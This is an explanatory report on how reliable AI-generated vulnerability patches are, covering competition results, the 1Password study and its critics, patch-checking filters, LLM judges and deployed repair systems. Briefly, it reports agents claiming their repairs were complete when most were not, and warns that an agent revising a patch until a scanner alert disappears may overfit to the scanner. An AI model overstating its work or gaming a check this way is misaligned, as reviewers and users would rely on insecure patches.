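| Team Atlanta | 83.8% | 0.4 | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | 79.2% | 0.6 | 219.4 |
| Theori | 31.7% | 16.3 | 210.7 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 23.3% | 13.5 | 153.7 |
| Shellphish | 100% | 0.1 | 135.9 |

Technical failures kept the other two finalists from earning many points for patches.

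Theori came third even though more than two-thirds of its patches were wrong. The penalty lowered its score by about 7%, just enough to drop it from second place. Most of the wrong patches from Theori and Fuzzing Brain came in bursts on one or two challenges. Cen Zhang and colleagues think the likely cause was strategy, such as generating many patches in parallel without removing duplicates. The two low percentages are therefore a poor measure of how reliable a typical patch from these systems was.

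Shellphish's perfect record is also less impressive than it looks. Its patches earned 54.3 points at 3 to 6 points each, so it scored with between 10 and 18 patches. If each patch had a 15% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the team would still have had a 5–20% chance of making no mistakes. Its system waited at least an hour before submitting and fuzzed each patched program for five minutes. Cen Zhang and colleagues attribute the result to this strict filtering and to which vulnerabilities the system happened to patch. Fuzzing alone can't explain it, because Fuzzing Brain also fuzzed its patched programs.

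The systems sometimes fixed bugs that the PoC did not trigger. In shadowsocks, a tool for getting around internet censorship, the organisers had put five similar buffer overflows into one long function. Three systems recognised the pattern and fixed overflows for which they had no PoC.

### General-purpose agents on the same vulnerabilities

A system's final score depended on much besides its patches. Trail of Bits and Theori, for example, stopped scoring partway through, probably because one challenge needed about a terabyte of disk space. Cen Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a separate comparison under laboratory conditions. They gave two simpler agents the PoC and crash report for each of the 63 vulnerabilities. The agents were Claude Code and MultiRetrieval, a basic patching agent from Team Atlanta's system, and both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

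The researchers automatically checked whether each patch compiled, stopped the PoC and passed the project's tests. Two experts then reviewed the patches that passed and found that 20 of Claude Code's 53 (38%) and 26 of MultiRetrieval's 57 (46%) were wrong. Claude Code correctly fixed 33 of the 63 vulnerabilities. Its patches cost about $120 to generate and took a person-week to review.

Some of the wrong patches left part of the fault in place. For example, the networking library Mongoose ships its code both as separate files and as one combined file, and the agents fixed the separate files named in the crash report but missed the combined one. Other patches broke behaviour that the tests did not cover. A patch to the image library libavif stopped the crash but produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures. A patch to the archive library Commons Compress turned relative links into absolute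 ones during unpacking, when it should only have checked that the links were safe.

Team Atlanta's and Trail of Bits' systems had error rates of 16% and 21%, about half those of the two agents. Extra checks probably account for some of the difference. The more accurate systems tested patches against several PoCs, fuzzed the patched program or had a language model criticise the patch. But these systems mostly patched vulnerabilities they had found themselves, which may also have been easier to fix.

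In *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026), members of Team Atlanta, the winning team, repeated the laboratory comparison with newer agents. They tested ten combinations of four agents and five models, using the versions available that February and default settings. Each agent had up to three attempts per vulnerability and saw the error messages from failed attempts. The researchers then read all 630 patches.

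The best combinations of model and agent correctly fixed about 45 of the 63 vulnerabilities (71%), and about 20% of their passing patches were wrong. The weakest fixed about 36, with about 40% of passing patches wrong. Claude Code had earlier fixed 33, but it had three full runs at each vulnerability and the newer agents had one, so comparing the counts understates the progress, if anything. The choice of model mattered more than the choice of agent, and the clearest improvement was from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. With only one run each, differences of a few patches between combinations could be chance.

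Across all ten combinations, 145 patches passed the automatic checks but were wrong. Team Atlanta sorted them by cause, counting some more than once.

| What was wrong | Patches |
|---|---|
| The patch changed or broke normal behaviour | 55 |
| It hid the symptom and left the cause | 38 |
| Its guard was too weak or incomplete | 28 |
| It misused a function or data type | 15 |
| It used the wrong security strategy | 15 |
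| Reviewers disagreed about it | 4 |

In one challenge based on Wireshark, which analyses network traffic, the program trusted a length stated in the incoming packet, which an attacker can set to anything. Many agents kept using that length in their patches because they had not identified its source. Another challenge involved Log4j2, a Java logging library that could fetch objects from other servers. Many agents restricted these lookups to certain protocols, but the reviewers counted this as wrong because the correct fix was to disable the lookups altogether.

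The wrong patches were spread across 34 of the 63 vulnerabilities, and the agents did not all fail on the same ones. Team Atlanta therefore showed GPT-5.3 Codex the passing patches from several agents and asked it to choose the best. Its choices were at least as good as the best single agent's patches in almost every comparison. Giving it more than three candidates did not reliably help.

### The 1Password experiment

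In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet describe the first project of 1Password's new security research team. They chose six vulnerabilities that had become public between 26 March and 12 May 2026. These were in the Linux kernel, Chrome, the mail server Exim, the messaging server ActiveMQ, Google's coding agent Gemini CLI, and Spring AI, a Java framework for building AI applications. The developers' own fix also had to be complicated, changing several files, functions or paths through the code. Hoodlet explained in an interview with Bressers (2026), *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, that they wanted vulnerabilities serious enough that defenders would be in a hurry and might turn to a language model.

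The researchers had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each work on every vulnerability in three ways: in a single attempt, in repeated attempts with a validator, and with freedom to explore. For each of these, they wrote nine prompts and ran each one 20 times. Some prompts deliberately gave the wrong cause or the wrong approach, as a mistaken bug report might. This produced 6,480 patches. They excluded 400 because the model appeared to have looked up the official fix, which left 6,080.

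According to 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), 26.0% of these patches fixed the vulnerability without unwanted changes. Another 20.1% fixed it but changed unrelated behaviour, for example by rejecting valid input. The remaining 53.9% failed to fix the vulnerability, introduced a new one, or both.

Most of that last group failed to fix the vulnerability. Underhill (2026), in *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time*, reports that 49.3% of all patches left at least one way to exploit it and 4.5% added a vulnerability. The two figures add up to almost exactly 53.9%. Underhill also reports that 2.2% of patches opened a new way to attack the software, and these are probably only some of the 4.5%.

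The information in the prompt made a large difference. 1Password reports that clean fixes rose to 31% when the prompt contained only verified information, and fell to 15% when it gave the wrong cause or approach. Underhill gives success rates of 65.0% with accurate guidance, 50.4% with none and 15.2% with wrong guidance. Underhill's rates probably include patches that fixed the vulnerability but changed other behaviour, since 46.1% of all patches fixed it with or without such changes. If so, 1Password's 15% may include them too, which would mean that clean fixes with wrong guidance were even rarer.

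According to Underhill's figures, wrong guidance was much worse than none. The models often followed it even when the results of running the program contradicted it. This is a particular danger for automatic repair, because the diagnosis may come from another program that is sometimes wrong.

### The Spring AI example

Spring AI passed users' text to an expression evaluator, a component that computes the value of a formula written as text. This evaluator could also run commands, so an attacker could send text that made the server run the attacker's code. Both models often responded by escaping certain characters in the user's text, which means marking them so that the evaluator treats them as ordinary text. That can stop the malicious input in the PoC, but the dangerous evaluator is still there, and an attacker may find an input that the escaping does not cover. 1Password prefers to switch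 to a restricted evaluator, which is safe even if malicious text reaches it.

1Password calls such patches fragile but still counts them as fixes if they block every known attack. More than a third of the patches that closed the hole were fragile. 1Password's *Closing the gap between assumption and reality* reports that only 17% of all patches were robust fixes. Maintainers may reasonably worry about fragility, since a later change to the program may open another route to the evaluator. But a fragile patch that blocks every known attack is still useful to an operator under attack today.

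### Objections to the 1Password study

The model that wrote each patch and the other model both graded it, and the researchers averaged the two grades. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a polemical blog post, criticizes the paper using its own data. The grades matched the researchers' human review only 65.9% of the time. For the Linux vulnerability, 248 patches contained an off-by-one error, in which a program counts one place too many or too few, and the graders detected it in 24. The graders compared the patches with the kernel maintainers' first fix, which had the same error. If the 224 missed patches count as adding a vulnerability, the rate rises from 4.5% to about 8%.

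The graders also missed errors in the Chrome patches. About 40% of the patches with the right overall design only moved the vulnerability to another part of the code, and the graders marked many of these as clean fixes. flyingpenguin concludes that the study's figures are false. But both known errors made the patches look better than they were, which suggests that the true rate of clean fixes was below 26%. The graders may also have erred in the other direction, by rejecting valid fixes that differed from the official one.

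A second group of objections concerns the test conditions. *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI* (Wheeler, 2026), a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation, summarises a review by Trail of Bits. The reviewers found that some prompts told the agent to apply the wrong fix or forbade it to run tests, and that the models ran at their default reasoning settings rather than the highest available. They also found that 86% of the patches counted (2,634 of 3,067) blocked the exploit provided. This does not contradict 1Password's results, because 1Password required a patch to close every known route. PatchBench showed a similar gap between the two standards.

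Testing wrong instructions is fair, because developers do receive mistaken reports. But the 26% average depends on how many of the prompts the researchers chose to make wrong. The 31% for accurate guidance is a better estimate of what the models could do with these six vulnerabilities. flyingpenguin also objects that the study has no human baseline. Without one, we cannot tell how much of the failure rate is due to the models and how much to the difficulty of the vulnerabilities.

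Both 1Password and its critics have a stake in the result. 1Password sells security products and used the paper to launch its research unit. Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, criticises the paper for arithmetic errors and for overlooking earlier research, but also points out that Trail of Bits was a partner in Patch the Planet, OpenAI's patching programme. The 1Password paper uses two patches from that programme as an example of what can go wrong. All three of the paper's authors had also worked at Trail of Bits. 1Password has released all 6,480 patches, so independent researchers could regrade them.

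1Password updated the work on 26 October 2026, and Hoodlet is not an author of the updates. The company's summary keeps the three main figures. Its title now specifies complex, novel vulnerabilities, after flyingpenguin criticised the original title for omitting that qualification. 1Password acknowledges feedback that its constraints may have limited what the tools could produce, and suggests studying whether stronger verification would change the outcome. It quotes Anthropic's advice to check patches by running them rather than reading them, and to keep human experts as the final reviewers for now.

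### Why the two trials differ

The 80% and 26% figures differ partly because they count different things. The 80% is a share of the patches that a team chose to submit or, in Team Atlanta's rerun, that passed automatic checks, while 1Password's 26% is a share of all attempts. A fairer comparison is between the 71% of vulnerabilities that the best agents fixed in the rerun and the 31% rate of clean fixes that 1Password found with accurate guidance.

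Much of the remaining gap comes from the choice of vulnerabilities. The competition's organisers wanted to cover many kinds of software and did not select mainly for difficulty. Many of their vulnerabilities had standard fixes, such as adding a missing bounds check, and a few were planted backdoors that only needed deleting. 1Password accepted only vulnerabilities with complicated fixes. It used just six, and success rates varied widely among them. The large number of attempts makes the average for these six precise, but it is weak evidence of how the models would do on other vulnerabilities. Replacing one that the models never fixed with one that they always fixed would raise the average by 17 percentage points.

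The agents in the rerun also had better information. They always received a working PoC and a crash report, and they saw the errors when a patch failed. Most of the competition's C vulnerabilities caused memory errors or other crashes that a sanitizer could detect. In Spring AI, the evaluator was working as designed, so the fix required a decision about what users should be allowed to run.

The settings and the models explain less of the difference in results. Both studies used default settings, and 1Password's models were newer than Team Atlanta's, which should have given 1Password better results. 1Password was also not always stricter about what counted as a fix. Team Atlanta counted the restricted lookups in Log4j2 as wrong, while 1Password could count the escaped characters in Spring AI as a fix.

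### Newer models

CyberScoop noted in *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken* that 1Password did not test Anthropic's Mythos or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and several other recent models in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* They tried seven combinations of agent and model on five pieces of software. Four contained flaws the researchers had investigated themselves, including some they had reported privately but the developers had not yet fixed. The fifth was a protocol they had altered for the test. None of the flaws had a public fix.

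Each repair had to keep the software working and received a score from 0 to 1, with partial credit. The best combination, OpenCode with GLM-5.3, averaged 0.32, while Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 0.23 and Claude Code with Opus 5 averaged 0.22. Every combination scored zero on two of the five programs. In a separate experiment on the same software, GPT-6 Sol averaged about 0.28. These scores are not percentages of correct patches. The researchers also chose software in their own areas of expertise, so the results may not hold for other vulnerabilities. Even so, they provide no evidence that newer models have solved the problem.

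The agents also judged their own work poorly. In 12 cases with a known score, an agent reported that its repair was complete, but 9 of these repairs earned less than full marks.

Heldt and colleagues then let an attacking agent read each patch and try to defeat it. The attacker won 115 of 117 rounds in which the defender had changed the code. This overstates how easily attackers got past working patches, because the attacker also won if the patch did not compile or broke the software. The rounds were also not independent, because the same sessions continued from one to the next. In the 524 tests where the original exploit no longer worked, another exploit succeeded 92 times (18%). This is a more direct measure, though some of the tests were on unfinished patches. *P2Patch* found a higher rate on known vulnerabilities. In 41 of 101 runs, the agent wrote a patch that stopped the first proof-of-concept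 exploit but failed against a later one for the same vulnerability.

Newer models have made secure patches cheaper to generate. Endor Labs, which sells security tools, runs its own benchmark of coding agents. In *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, Haynes (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 ranked first, just ahead of GPT-6 Astra, passing the functional tests on 87.2% of tasks and the security tests on 37.4%. Each verified secure fix cost about $10 to produce, 47% less than with Opus 5. But Haynes estimates that human review of the same run would cost about $7,800, because a reviewer would have to read every patch to find out which were secure.

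## Can software tell correct patches from wrong ones?

A patch filter is a program that accepts or rejects patches that have already passed the tests. If filters were accurate enough, they could replace the human reviewer, and it would matter less how many wrong patches a repair tool writes. A filter can err by accepting a wrong patch or by rejecting a correct one. A filter that rejects everything never accepts a wrong patch, so judging a filter requires both error rates.

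### Added tests and crash detection

The most direct kind of filter runs the patched program on more inputs and looks for crashes and memory errors, so nobody has to work out the correct output. *Better Test Cases for Better Automated Program Repair* (Yang, Zhikhartsev and colleagues, 2017) describes such a filter for C programs, called Opad. A fuzzer repeatedly alters the inputs from the project's own tests until it has found no new path through the code for two hours. Opad runs the resulting tests on both the old program and the patched one. It rejects the patch if the patched program crashes where the old one did not, or makes more memory errors.

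Opad compares the patched program with the old one because large programs have other bugs that the patch was not meant to fix. For 53% of the bugs in the study, even the correctly patched program failed some tests that the old program had failed.

Opad rejected 321 of 427 wrong patches (75%) written by GenProg, AE, Kali and SPR. But 248 of the 321 were for a single bug in libtiff. Without that bug, Opad caught 73 of 179 (41%). It also rejected the correct patch for the libtiff bug, so it did not separate right from wrong in that case. The correct patch let the program continue to an outdated check that the old program had never reached, and the check made it crash. In total, Opad rejected correct patches for 3 of 13 bugs.

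Crash detection is much less useful in languages that prevent most memory errors. Xiong and colleagues adapted Opad's checks to Java and tried them on 110 wrong patches. The checks caught none with up to 20 generated tests per patch, and three with up to 50.

Tests with expected outputs could catch more wrong patches, but if a language model writes the tests, the expected outputs will be guesses. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) reports that of 105 model-written tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed on the correct patch. The tests were meant to strengthen weak benchmark tasks. Benchmark designers can discard the faulty tests because they already have a correct patch to run them on, but someone fixing a new vulnerability does not have one.

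### Comparing execution traces

Xiong and colleagues built PATCH-SIM, a filter that works without expected outputs. It is based on the assumption that a correct patch changes how the program runs only slightly on inputs that already worked, and more on inputs that triggered the bug.

PATCH-SIM first generates random test inputs and runs them on the old program. For each run, it records a trace, the sequence of statements executed. It then finds the existing test with the most similar trace. PATCH-SIM treats the new input as one the program handles correctly if that test passed, and as one that triggers the bug if it failed.

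Next, PATCH-SIM runs all the tests before and after the patch and measures how much each trace has changed. The distance between two traces is

distance = 1 − (length of the longest common subsequence) / (length of the longer trace)

The longest common subsequence is the longest series of statements that appears in both traces in the same order. If two traces of ten statements share eight in order, the distance is 0.2. PATCH-SIM rejects a patch if the trace of any working input changes by 0.25 or more, or if the largest change among working inputs is at least as big as the average change among failing inputs.

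This technique catches the jKali patch described earlier, which made a charting method stop immediately. The tests that drew charts still passed, but their traces no longer included any drawing.

PATCH-SIM rejected 62 of 110 wrong patches (56%) and none of the 29 correct ones. When Xiong and colleagues ran it on 194 fixes by human developers, it rejected 16 (8%). In ten of those cases, the program behaved almost as before but executed different statements, for example because the fix called another method that does the same job. PATCH-SIM could reject a security fix that replaces a dangerous component, as 1Password recommended for Spring AI, for the same reason.

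PATCH-SIM did worse on a larger set of patches. *Automated Classification of Overfitting Patches with Statically Extracted Code Features* (Ye, Gu and colleagues, 2019) reports that it rejected 249 of 641 wrong patches (39%) and 51 of 237 correct ones (22%).

### Classifiers trained on code features

Ye and colleagues built a filter called ODS that classifies patches as correct or wrong without running the program. It describes each patch by 202 features of the code, such as whether the patch uses a local or a global variable, adds a check for a missing value, or moves existing code. A machine-learning model learns from labelled examples which combinations of features are typical of wrong patches. ODS takes about 13 seconds per patch, compared with about 30 minutes for PATCH-SIM.

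On 902 patches from 19 repair tools, ODS rejected 620 of 654 wrong patches (95%) and 66 of 248 correct ones (27%). In that test, it could train on other patches from the same projects. On projects it had not seen, it rejected 70% of the wrong patches and 19% of the correct ones. Even those figures may be too favourable, because people wrote all the correct patches in that experiment and repair tools wrote all the wrong ones. The model may have learned partly to recognise whether a person or a tool wrote the patch.

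A classifier of this kind flags patches that resemble typical wrong ones, and such a resemblance is weaker evidence than a failing test. ODS rejected three patches that were identical to the developers' fixes. Each replaced a method call with a call to another version of the same method, and ODS had no feature for that kind of change.

ODS and PATCH-SIM often catch different patches. Of the 110 wrong patches in PATCH-SIM's original evaluation, ODS caught 70 and PATCH-SIM caught 62, but only 40 were caught by both. Rejecting every patch that either filter flagged would have removed 92 of the 110 (84%), but also 5 of the 29 correct ones.

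### Language models as judges

A language model can judge a patch by reading it, as a human reviewer would. Ugare and Chandra (2026), in *Agentic Code Reasoning*, report that Claude Opus 4.5 judged 93% of 200 patches correctly without running the project's code. They had the model fill in a template with what each patch changes and what happens in each test. In one example from Django, two patches both seem to print the last two digits of a year. One calls `format`, normally a built-in Python function. Filling in the template led the model to look up the name, and it found that the patched file defines its own `format` function, which fails when given a number.

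However, the model could see the developers' fix and the tests, and a patch counted as correct if it passed those tests. The 93% therefore measures how well the model predicts test results. It does not show whether the model can recognise a wrong patch that passes the tests.

In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, Shi, Wei and colleagues at Google (2025) collected 115 patches for 48 bugs that sanitizers had found. Every patch passed the test that reproduced its bug, but human raters considered only 44 of them valid. For each bug, Gemini 2.5 Pro used the developers' fix to draft a list of requirements for a valid patch, and people corrected the list. With the corrected lists, the model accepted about 41 of the 44 valid patches and 22 of the 71 invalid ones. Valid patches made up 65% of those it accepted, up from 38% of the full set.

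Without the human corrections to the lists, the model accepted only about 29 of the valid patches, largely because the lists required incidental details of the developers' fixes. Some of the remaining errors may be due to an unclear standard for validity. The three human raters initially disagreed about 34 of the 115 patches, including 14 of the 22 invalid patches that the model accepted.

A new vulnerability has no developer fix to base requirements on. In *Abstain and Validate*, Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues (2025) tested a filter that doesn't need one. The model writes criteria from the bug report and the original code, then checks the patch against them in a second request. On 50 sanitizer bugs, an average of 50% of the patches that passed the reproduction test were correct. Keeping only the 10% of patches in which the model was most confident raised this to 62%, and a version of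 the filter without written criteria reached 65%.

The filter gave no meaningful improvement for data races, in which parts of a program use the same memory at the same time without coordination, or for uses of values the program had never set. These were the two most common types of bug and made up 30 of the 50 bugs. The filter worked better on crashes caused by missing objects in Java programs, where the strictest setting raised the share of acceptable patches from 38% to 62%.

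Cambronero and colleagues also had a model decide in advance which bugs were worth attempting. On 174 bugs reported by people, the combination raised the success rate from 11% to 53%, but left patches for only 12 bugs. A misleading bug report can lead an agent to an unsafe fix that passes the tests, and a judge whose criteria come from the same report may then approve it.

Model judges also reject code that already meets its requirements. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) describes this as a tendency to "over-correct" and proposes asking the judge for a corrected version, then running both. If both versions pass the tests and give the same outputs, the correction was unnecessary and the original is accepted.

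Some judges are meant to predict whether engineers will accept a patch, not whether it is correct. The judge in *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025) is designed to discard patches that work but use old libraries or make unwanted style changes. This can save reviewers time, but the judge's approval is only weak evidence that a patch is safe to deploy without review.

The Google studies used Gemini 2.5 Pro, and newer models may judge patches better. But the agents that Heldt and colleagues tested in 2026 were still bad at judging their own repairs.

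### Filters compared with random selection

Many published results come from test sets that make filters look better than they would be in practice. Researchers often combined patches from separate experiments in which the repair tools had different time limits. Some added human-written patches or artificial examples to make correct patches as common as wrong ones.

Williams, Avraam and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Practical Shortcomings of Patch Overfitting Detection Techniques*, instead used correct and wrong patches in the proportions that repair tools produce. One set has 819 patches for 92 Java bugs from ten older tools given the same time limit, and 16% are correct. The other has 170 patches for 50 bugs from RepairLLaMA, a tool based on a language model, and 37% are correct. They ran six filters but left one out of the main comparison because it crashed on more than half of the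 older tools' patches.

The main result is that random selection beat the filters for 71% to 96% of bugs, depending on the filter. The comparison was based on how many patches a developer might have to inspect to find a correct one. Suppose a bug has ten patches, two of them correct, and a filter accepts both correct patches and three wrong ones. The developer might inspect the three wrong ones first, so the filter's count is four. For random selection, the count is the number of patches the developer must pick to have at least a 95% chance of including a correct one. That number is eight in this example, so the filter would win. Random selection won if its count was lower or the same, or if the filter had rejected every correct patch.

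The percentages cover the 45 bugs for which the older tools had produced at least one correct patch. For 16 of these, every patch was correct, so random selection needed only one pick and no filter could do better. Without those 16 bugs, the range falls to 55–93%, which means each filter still failed to beat random selection for most of the remaining bugs. However, two of the five filters needed slightly fewer inspections on average than random selection (8.5 and 8.6, compared with 9.0).

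The filter Invalidator, which runs extra tests, accepted 92% of the correct patches but also 65% of the wrong ones. LLM4PatchCorrect, which uses a language model, was much better at rejecting wrong patches, but it also rejected every correct patch for 21 of the 45 bugs.

Filters may also become less effective as repair tools improve. One of the five measures how closely the code resembles ordinary human code. It rejected 49% of the older tools' wrong patches but only 23% of RepairLLaMA's. Williams and colleagues suggest that this is because language models write code that looks more like human code.

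LLM4PatchCorrect runs on StarCoder-7B, a small and much older model, so the study does not show that a current frontier model would do as badly. The study measures how well filters help a developer who inspects patches until one is right. If nobody inspects the patches, the relevant measure is how many of the accepted ones are correct.

### How a filter changes the share of correct patches

On the older tools' patches, LLM4PatchCorrect kept 45% of the correct patches and rejected 87% of the wrong ones. The table uses Bayes' rule (see the theory section) to calculate the share of accepted patches that are correct, starting from 100 patches that passed the tests and varying how many of them are correct. It also covers the same filter on RepairLLaMA's patches, where it kept 37% of the correct ones and rejected 77% of the wrong ones, and the judge with human-corrected requirements, which kept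 93% and rejected 69%.

| Filter and source of its error rates | Correct patches before filtering | Correct patches rejected | Wrong patches accepted | Share of accepted patches that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM4PatchCorrect, older tools | 16 | 9 | 11 | 40% |
| LLM4PatchCorrect, older tools | 50 | 28 | 6.5 | 78% |
| LLM4PatchCorrect, older tools | 80 | 44 | 2.6 | 93% |
| LLM4PatchCorrect, RepairLLaMA | 80 | 50 | 4.6 | 87% |
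| Judge from Shi and colleagues | 80 | 5 | 6.2 | 92% |

The first two rows show how a balanced test set makes a filter look better than it would be in practice. With the same error rates, 78% of the accepted patches are correct when half of all patches are correct, but only 40% are correct when the mix of correct and wrong patches is realistic.

Suppose 80 of 100 patches are correct, which is close to the share the best agents achieved on the DARPA competition's vulnerabilities. LLM4PatchCorrect would raise that share to 93%, but it would also reject 44 of the 80 correct patches. Each of those rejections leaves a vulnerability open until someone writes or approves another fix. The judge with corrected requirements would reach almost the same share and reject only about five correct patches, but it depends on people who already know the right fix.

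These figures are reliable only if error rates measured on one set of patches also apply to another. The two sets of rates for LLM4PatchCorrect show that error rates may not carry over, and wrong patches from a strong agent are probably harder to recognise than those from older tools.

### Checks that work better for vulnerabilities

Patches for vulnerabilities that cause crashes are easier to check than most patches, because there is usually a proof of concept (PoC), an input that triggers the crash. A filter can run each patched program on fuzzed variants of the PoC and on harmless inputs, as PatchBench does, and can also fuzz it for new crashes. PatchBench's extra checks rejected about two-fifths of the Codex patches that had stopped the original PoC, but still accepted a few wrong ones.

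A filter for new vulnerabilities would probably do worse, because PatchBench relies on a known correct fix to select the inputs and supply the expected outputs. Without such a fix, a filter cannot easily distinguish a variant of the vulnerability from an unrelated bug, the problem that made Opad reject correct patches. It can still compare the patched program with the old one on harmless inputs, but it has no expected output for inputs that used to crash, so it would accept the defensive patch to PHP's range() function.

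Using several PoCs helps if they reach the fault by different routes. The DARPA competition also tested each team's patches against the other teams' PoCs, which the team's own system had not seen. Fuzzing the patched program did not guarantee accuracy, since Shellphish and Fuzzing Brain both did it and got very different results.

Agreement between separate attempts may also indicate that a patch is correct. In a live system at Google, Cambronero and colleagues ran the repair agent up to five times per bug, filtered the patches, and used a majority vote to choose one. Before the vote, the system standardized the names in the code so that patches differing only in names counted as the same.

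Agreement between two agents is stronger evidence that a patch is correct when their mistakes are independent. If each is wrong 20% of the time, both are then wrong only 4% of the time, and they make the same mistake even less often. But mistakes are often not independent. In the experiment by Yu, Shi and colleagues, failures clustered on certain vulnerabilities, where agreement could give false confidence. Team Atlanta's results are more encouraging, since its ten combinations of agent and model did not all fail on the same vulnerabilities. Agreement between different models should therefore be better evidence than agreement between repeated runs of one model.

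### What a formal proof guarantees

A test checks a program on one input. A formal proof can show that a program meets a specification, a precise statement of what it must do, on every input the specification covers. A computer program checks each step of the proof, so the person relying on the proof does not have to trust whoever wrote it.

*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) provides specifications and proofs for all 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. In one issue, Matplotlib cut off parts of some histograms because it calculated the edges of the plot from a simplified set of points. The specification requires the box around the plot to contain every point and each side of the box to touch at least one. Without the second condition, a program could meet the specification by always returning an enormous box.

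Proving properties of all the code that a fix calls would take too much work, so Ma and colleagues model only the new or changed code and state assumptions, called axioms, about the existing functions it uses. In the Matplotlib case, one axiom is that a function returns the points unchanged and in order when set to keep all of them. An AI agent then writes the fix and its proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. Two other verification systems are available.

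Several checks test whether the specification is strong enough. The original faulty code must fail it, and so must most versions of the fix that contain a deliberate small error. Other AI agents try to write wrong programs that meet the specification, and look for inputs on which the specification does not match the real code.

The proof leaves three gaps:

- The specification may not express what the developers wanted.
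- An axiom may be false, though the researchers test each one on many inputs.
- The proof is about a model of the fix, while the project runs a patch in Python. The researchers compare the model with the real code on at least 100,000 inputs. For Lean, an agent must first translate the model into Python, a step that they call the weakest link in the guarantee.

When Ma and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8 on these issues, about a quarter of its patches that passed the hidden tests broke the specification on at least one input. The model solved 95.1% of the issues when given a correct formal specification, up from 85.0% without one. When it had to write its own specification, it did no better than without one.

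Only 56% of the specifications the model wrote passed an audit. Most of the others covered only part of the required behaviour, so a wrong patch could still be proved to meet them. The correct specifications came from agents that could see the developers' fix and tests, which do not exist for a new vulnerability.

Some security requirements are easier to specify because they apply to every program, such as never reading memory outside the permitted area. Proving that a patched program meets this requirement would rule out a whole class of attacks, including ones that no fuzzer had found. It would not show that the program still does its job, because the defensive patch to range() could meet the requirement, and so could a patch that deletes the feature. Other requirements are specific to the program. To prove that a patch stops one customer from opening another's files, someone must first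 state who is allowed to open which files.

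## Records from systems in use

Several companies now use AI to write security patches for widely used software. They mostly report how many bugs they have fixed. Of the three systems in the table, only Patch the Planet has a public count of faults that its merged patches introduced.

| System | What it fixes | Who approves a patch | Published results | Published count of faulty patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
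| Chrome's repair agents (Google) | Security bugs in the browser | A developer | 1,072 bugs fixed in two releases, by people and AI together | None |
| Agentic Autofix (GitHub) | Security alerts in customers' code | The customer | An earlier version cleared old alerts at four times the human-only rate | None |
| Patch the Planet (OpenAI and Trail of Bits) | Bugs in open-source projects | The project's maintainers | Merged patches for 472 issues | 21 regressions in over 130 merged pull requests |

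### Two early systems

Facebook announced SapFix in 2018. The tool wrote fixes for crashes that Sapienz, the company's automatic testing tool, had found in Facebook's apps. SapFix tested each fix and then sent it to an engineer, who decided whether to use it.

Google (2024) announced that it was using AI to patch security bugs faster. According to Meta (2025), Google was the first to use language models on crashes found by fuzzing, and its system fixed 15% of the bugs in a private collection. This figure is a share of bugs, so it does not measure how many of the patches that reached a reviewer were wrong. A system with this fix rate can still save work if it seldom offers a bad patch for the bugs it fails to fix.

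### Chrome

In *Stronger with every update* (2026), Google's Chrome security team describes a much larger system. Software first removes spam and duplicates from the incoming bug reports, runs the proof of concept if there is one, rates each bug's severity and assigns it to a developer. A fixing agent then writes several candidate patches, and a critic agent chooses among them. The two agents go back and forth as a programmer and a reviewer would, checking that the code works and follows Google's style rules. Other agents write tests for the fix and make sure the tests run on every platform Chrome supports before a developer reviews the patch.

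Chrome 149 and 150 together fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 major releases combined. Language models now write candidate fixes for most of Chrome's vulnerabilities, but Google does not say how many fixes developers accepted, rewrote or threw away.

Better bug-finding also explains much of the increase. By March 2026 the team had received more bug reports than in all of 2025, and its own agents were also searching the code. The 1,072 Chrome fixes show that developers can handle far more patches with AI's help, but not how reliable those patches are.

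In August 2026, the newsletter AppSec Santa criticized Google for not publishing how many fixes were reverted (later removed by developers), how many regressions occurred, or how often the critic agent rejected the fixing agent's work. The newsletter added that the missing figures were not evidence of defective fixes.

Google monitors the release version of Chrome for new crashes and regressions. This should expose a patch that makes the browser unstable, because users run into the problem soon after the update. An incomplete fix is harder to notice, since the remaining vulnerability causes no trouble until someone finds it.

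Google also uses CodeMender, a repair agent from DeepMind, and Big Sleep, a bug-finding agent, to check changes to Chrome's code every 24 hours. In May 2026 these checks stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities from reaching users. Here the agents look for mistakes in new code, so the figure doesn't measure the quality of CodeMender's patches.

### GitHub's Autofix

GitHub's first repair tool, Copilot Autofix, suggests a change when a scanner reports a possible vulnerability, and a developer decides whether to use it. The newsletter AppSec Santa quotes GitHub's launch claim that the suggestions fix more than two-thirds of the vulnerabilities found "with little or no editing". It also quotes GitHub's documentation, which warns that a suggestion may contain invalid code, change the wrong place or be wrong about what the code should do, and that the system does not understand the programmer's intent.

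The newer Agentic Autofix can work through thousands of old alerts. Marcelo Oliveira, a vice president at GitHub, described it in an interview, *GitHub Agentic Autofix* (Zorz, 2026). After writing a patch, the agent reruns the scanners and the project's tests. Oliveira gave two figures, both measuring speed. He said that customers using the previous version, which only made suggestions, fixed old alerts at four times the rate of people working without it, and that Autofix had saved developers more than 1.5 million hours of security review in 2025.

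These checks cannot ensure that fixes are effective and do not break anything, although Oliveira said they do. One of the scanners, CodeQL, analyses code without running it and looks for patterns known to be dangerous. An alert disappears when the scanner no longer detects such a pattern, but an attack may still work. An agent that keeps revising its patch until the alert disappears may also overfit to the scanner, and the project's old tests are a weak safeguard against that.

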